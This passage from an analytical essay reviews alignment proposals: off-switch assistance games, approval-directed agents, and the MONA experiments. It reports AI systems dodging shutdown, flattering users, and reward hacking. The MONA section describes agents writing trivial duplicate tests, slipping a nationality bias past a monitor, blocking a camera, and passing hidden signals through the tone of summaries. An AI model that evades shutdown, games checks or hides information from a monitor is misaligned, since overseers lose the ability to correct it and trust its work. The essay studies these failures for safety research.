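This works only while the AI can't avoid the place where the command takes effect. If it can, the faulty AI takes a detour around it, and the game loses money again. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound AI shut down, so the game is worth nothing. Designers could instead offer exactly the reward the AI would have received by carrying on. That works if the detour slightly lowers the AI's reward, but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the AI can put the off switch's hardware to another use.

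Carey also tests a safeguard that Milli and her co-authors proposed, in which the AI obeys for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if it predicted its orders accurately. He imagines an AI that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It predicts its orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then does the bad action every time. This is an example of what worried the reader of Shah's newsletter.

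Carey picked numbers that make the game a losing one, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. He argues that people want an off switch for when something else has failed, and that a switch that depends on the prior and the reward formula may fail along with them. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove. He thought such a system was feasible within CIRL, but he didn't build one.

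A standard mistake model can cause similar trouble without any programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks she may want one at the side and one on top. It assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, so if she wanted one of each, she would be equally likely to start with either. Suppose the robot initially gives her real goal a 30% probability. If she puts her block at the side, that probability rises to only 46%, so the robot puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal and puts the last block at the side. The shape comes out wrong either way, as it does whenever the robot's initial belief in the wrong goal is above two thirds.

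Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this with a robot that expects her to choose her move partly for what it will tell the robot. Placing a block at the side then signals one goal and placing it on top signals the other, and she can get the shape she wants whatever the robot believes at the start. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational human and covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They argue that such a robot also responds more to people's actions when those people aren't trying to teach it. But they replaced one model of the human with another, and they tested their robot only on this block-building example.

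### Russell's replies

According to Turner, Russell wants designers to ensure realizability and to let the AI add features it didn't previously know about. Turner put "somehow" in brackets when describing the second idea. New features could help when the old ones fail to explain what people do. They are less likely to help an AI like Carey's, which predicts people perfectly and so has no sign that anything is missing. Carey adds that an AI can't feasibly reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, which could exclude the truth again.

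Russell also defends writing a rule for learning values instead of writing down the values themselves. Alexander had said that this only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to get the rule right the first time. Russell compared the task to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. He said that writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even though the algorithm isn't the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule is almost certainly much simpler than human values themselves, but he pointed out that nobody knows one. Computer scientists can check a square-root algorithm by squaring its output, but they have no comparable check for a rule that learns values.

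Alexander's other charge was that nobody knows how to build an assistance game with deep learning. Developers train a network by adjusting it towards whatever scores well, and he saw no natural place in that process for uncertainty about human preferences. Russell answered that this is a problem only for systems built entirely from deep learning, and that future AI might combine networks with parts that people program. He noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, plays by old-fashioned tree search. Yudkowsky granted that such systems can pursue a precisely defined goal in an artificial world that their programmers fully understand, but he doubted that the method would work for general intelligence or for goals in the real world.

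### The Minecraft experiment

Three years later, Russell and seven colleagues built a system much like the one he had described. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an AI helps people build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

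A standard deep learning method had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after tuning, it built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

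The choice of simulated human turned out to matter a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight:

| Simulated human | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Two trained only to earn reward | 99–100% |
| Imitation of real players | 30–41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 66–75% |
| Real people | 80% |

The two reward-trained models predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants, which is direct evidence that assuming people are rational makes assistants worse. The combined models produced the best assistants and learned from only 18 recorded sessions by five people, so a useful model of human mistakes for this task did not require a complete science of human behaviour.

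Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

These results rebut the claim that nobody can build an assistance game with deep learning, at least for a small artificial world. They bear much less on Turner's complaint, because the experiment supplies most of the components on his list. The game specifies who the human is, the plan defines exactly what she wants, and the assistant's network can represent any possible plan. During training, designers know every goal and can score every block correctly. Only the mistake model is uncertain, and an error there wastes some blocks. The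 experiment also has no off switch, so it doesn't test whether a mistaken assistant would accept shutdown.

Theoretical work has made progress under similarly generous conditions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also coauthored, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earns at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Guaranteeing more is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. But the assistant sees the reward after every round, while outside a game it would have to infer the reward. The results also assume that the human follows a learning algorithm and that her preferences can change, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan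 and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if a machine nudged people's preferences as Russell fears.

Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work but sketch how their approach might apply to them. Chat messages would be the moves, one language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The researchers expect this assistant to ask more questions and have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated person wouldn't fool the judge. The assistant would still learn to satisfy the judge, so designers would have to get the judge right as well.

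## Is an agent guided by human approval more forgiving of errors?

An agent that acts on predicted approval probably copes better with random errors than one that pursues inferred preferences, but it is no safer when an error makes a bad action look good to the person rating it. Turner proposed this kind of agent as the more robust design, taking the idea from Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014).

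### How the agent chooses

Christiano's agent takes whichever action it predicts its overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought. Hugh usually doesn't rate the actions in practice, so he can oversee many agents at once, and the agent can assume he has hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants.

The earlier off-switch example shows how this differs from an assistance game. Waiting for the human who errs 10% of the time was worth 6.8, so an assistance-game robot would avoid the switch if it could then learn what she wants and get her 7.5. An approval-directed robot instead predicts how she would rate each option. She would presumably give a low rating to a robot that dodges its off switch, so it waits. This leaves her 0.7 worse off on average but still in control.

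In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that could take its user's brain apart to learn everything about her values. He thinks even a fairly simple agent could predict that she would disapprove. She might approve if she knew what the agent knew and agreed the case was urgent enough, and Christiano considers that the right result.

The drawback is that the agent's decisions can be no better than its own judgement or Hugh's, whichever is weaker. In chess, it would play moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hopes to get around this by having Hugh rate much smaller steps, such as choosing which lines of play to explore, and by having earlier agents help him judge later ones.

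Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If he would instead rate driving onto a bridge that collapses −1,000, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9 and the agent stays put. The −1,000 is illustrative, but if designers got the scale wrong, the agent could take a risk that kills someone.

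### Turner's two claims

Turner claimed that an agent guided by human approval has little reason to pursue instrumental subgoals, because it does what a predictor recommends at each step and nobody has selected it to maximise a signal. He argued that only a very specific kind of policy pursues such subgoals, and that maximisation reliably produces such a policy, which is otherwise "vanishingly unlikely" to arise.

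He also claimed that errors in predicting approval would make the agent worse at its job without turning it against people. Christiano had argued the same with the example of an overseer, Hugh, who is too apathetic to evaluate anything properly. The agent would become half-hearted, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

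Both claims are weaker than they look, because the agent still picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose it has 10,000 possible actions, and the predictor is right about all of them except one bad action, which it rates above the rest. The agent takes the bad action every time, even though the predictor is 99.99% accurate. If the error is random, the action will probably be useless rather than harmful. But the predictor may also be right that Hugh would give an action a high rating, because the action would fool him, and then the agent deceives him without having aimed to.

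Christiano saw this problem and hoped to solve it by making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it would never look for Hugh's mistakes. He thought the most important open question about the design was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goal-directed behaviour. He later added that if real people supply the ratings, the agent's proposals may end up optimised to distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them. He noted that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

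Turner has since argued that designers should not build agents that have a reason to search for inputs that fool their evaluator. He thinks this rules out approval-directed agents with a rich set of possible actions, so he no longer seems to defend the alternative he preferred in 2019.

### The discussion under the review

A commenter on *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* asked whether approval direction has the same problem as Russell's proposal, since designers would still need a model of the person and would also have to specify what it means for her to consider something at length. Turner replied that he was comparing how badly the designs fail, not how many problems they have. He also thought the agent wouldn't need to locate the person, because developers could train a predictor on examples of ratings and have the agent follow it.

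Christiano's view was closer to the commenter's. He wrote that the abstract design requires defining "the user" and "upon reflection", and that these problems are equally serious for both approaches. Training on examples avoids the definitions, as Turner said, but the examples have to come from reflection that people can carry out, such as a week of work with AI assistants. Nobody knows whether such reflection would leave people well enough informed.

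Christiano has a good reason to think that people can judge actions more easily than outcomes. A person might need to be much wiser than anyone alive to judge an entire future, but she needs to know only what the agent knows to judge an action. Suppose the agent must pick one of two boxes, and one holds a diamond. She can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence.

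Another commenter argued that an approval-directed agent has an incentive to hide discoveries its operator would rather not know about, such as an easy way to kill everyone or a proof that God does not exist, or to act as if it had never made them. Turner answered that the agent's underlying model would still be accurate. The commenter replied that even this depends on whether people would approve of an accurate model, and that designers would have to check whether people would approve of every other desirable property, for all users and all cases. This is a serious objection, because the agent would be honest only to the extent that people approve of honesty.

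A third commenter described approval direction as one way of "decoupling action from utility", which means separating how a system chooses its action from the pursuit of an outcome. The main variants were these:

| Design | What it works out | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-directed AI | Which action would best achieve a goal | Takes that action |
| Plan printer | Which action would best achieve a goal | Prints a description of it |
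| Approval-directed agent | Which action a person would approve of if she heard it described | Takes that action |
| Counterfactual oracle | Which prediction would be true if an unlikely event erased it | Prints that prediction |

Turner agreed that separation helps with many incentive problems, including shutdown and wireheading. He suggested adding imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. He didn't want to add AIs that merely limit their impact, because the pursuit of utility still shapes what they do.

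One objection from commenters was that training a whole system at once can't easily distinguish a plan printer from a system that makes its operators believe they are looking at a good plan. Another was that a printed plan could include an argument for removing the system's restrictions. The commenter who raised this first applied it to approval-directed agents, but applied it to plan printers instead after Turner asked why such a plan would earn more approval than one designed purely to please. Another commenter worried that people might keep choosing systems that optimise harder until one rewrites itself as an ordinary goal-directed agent.

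### Training a model to please its raters

Developers already train chatbots on human approval, but this differs from Christiano's design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that score well. The chatbot learns whatever habits earned high scores, and those scores reflect quick reactions rather than long thought. This training is still useful evidence about what happens when people like something that is bad for them.

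In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

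The quick reversal fits Christiano's prediction that people would soon notice this kind of mistake. But the testing before release counts against his argument, since collecting more ratings will not expose an error that the raters enjoy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it.

The case doesn't prove that ratings are the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the stage of imitating example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly finds that raters prefer slightly more validating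 answers on average, but often in cases where agreeing is appropriate. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in raters and proves that it predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. These results suggest that flattery usually doesn't start with training on ratings, though such training can make it worse under particular conditions.

### The MONA experiments

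The closest experimental test of approval direction is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author. It describes Christiano's proposal as a similar target. In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps and that the overseer can't detect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an action $a$ in state $s$ only on

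$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that increases its reward later, unless the set-up itself looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the rating it is about to get.

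The MONA paper compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitting code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

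In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat this by describing English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged it. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

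The third task was a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released results for neural-network agents. In those results, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. MONA also stopped an agent that started out always cheating from doing so.

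These results support Turner's claim about instrumental subgoals, at least for simple tasks. The results on errors are more mixed. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the grid task, the MONA agent's proper behavior became less consistent, much as Turner would expect. But very noisy approval was worse at preventing cheating than no approval.

Cheating also returned in the loan task when approval depended on results. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used its score as the approval, and the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, and this result is a reason not to let him use it. But other researchers have proposed hindsight as a remedy for flattery. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of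 outcomes and address flattery some other way, since MONA can't prevent one-step tricks.

MONA can also make an agent less capable. Experts at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a blunder, so no overseer would have approved it in advance, and an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find a move like it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems. They add that it removes only the incentive that training creates for scheming over many steps, so a model could still scheme this way for some other reason.

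The overseer in the grid task was unrealistically good, since the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly. Heath replaced it with a learned predictor of good and bad behaviour. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had little chance to learn either the task or how to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether MONA works with the imperfect approval a real system would have.

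### Turner's later view of reward

The note Turner later put above his review refers to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In it, he argued that reward only strengthens the tendencies that led to it, whereas many researchers had expected a system trained by reinforcement learning to come to want reward. If somebody presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make it think about the button. A robot that later learned what the button does would have little reason to seize it, since pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead of the rubbish. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making them care mainly about it.

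Turner's 2019 claim about instrumental subgoals depends most on a view he now rejects, that training shapes policies to maximise a reward signal. He had contrasted such policies with approval-directed agents. If training rarely produces reward maximisers, ordinary agents may be less dangerous than he assumed. Training an agent on approval may also fail to produce one guided by approval, as Christiano had warned in 2014 with the same comparison to evolution. The deference objection doesn't depend on the rejected view, because it concerns an AI that maximises expected utility by assumption. Turner's worries about locating the human and modelling her mistakes don't depend on that view either.

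According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern criticised the essay, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Other critics cite systems such as AlphaZero, which search ahead for high-scoring moves, as counterexamples. In 2023 Turner added that the essay is about methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning from a model of the world. This is a large concession if future systems rely on planning.

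The agent that blocked the camera 91.5% of the time is an awkward case for Turner because its developers used one of the methods his essay does cover. He responds to cases like this by distinguishing between finding an unintended way to score and wanting the score for its own sake, and says he denied only the second. The distinction is fair, but it does not solve the problem of the blocked camera.

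Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model nudged towards rewriting its own reward function did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.
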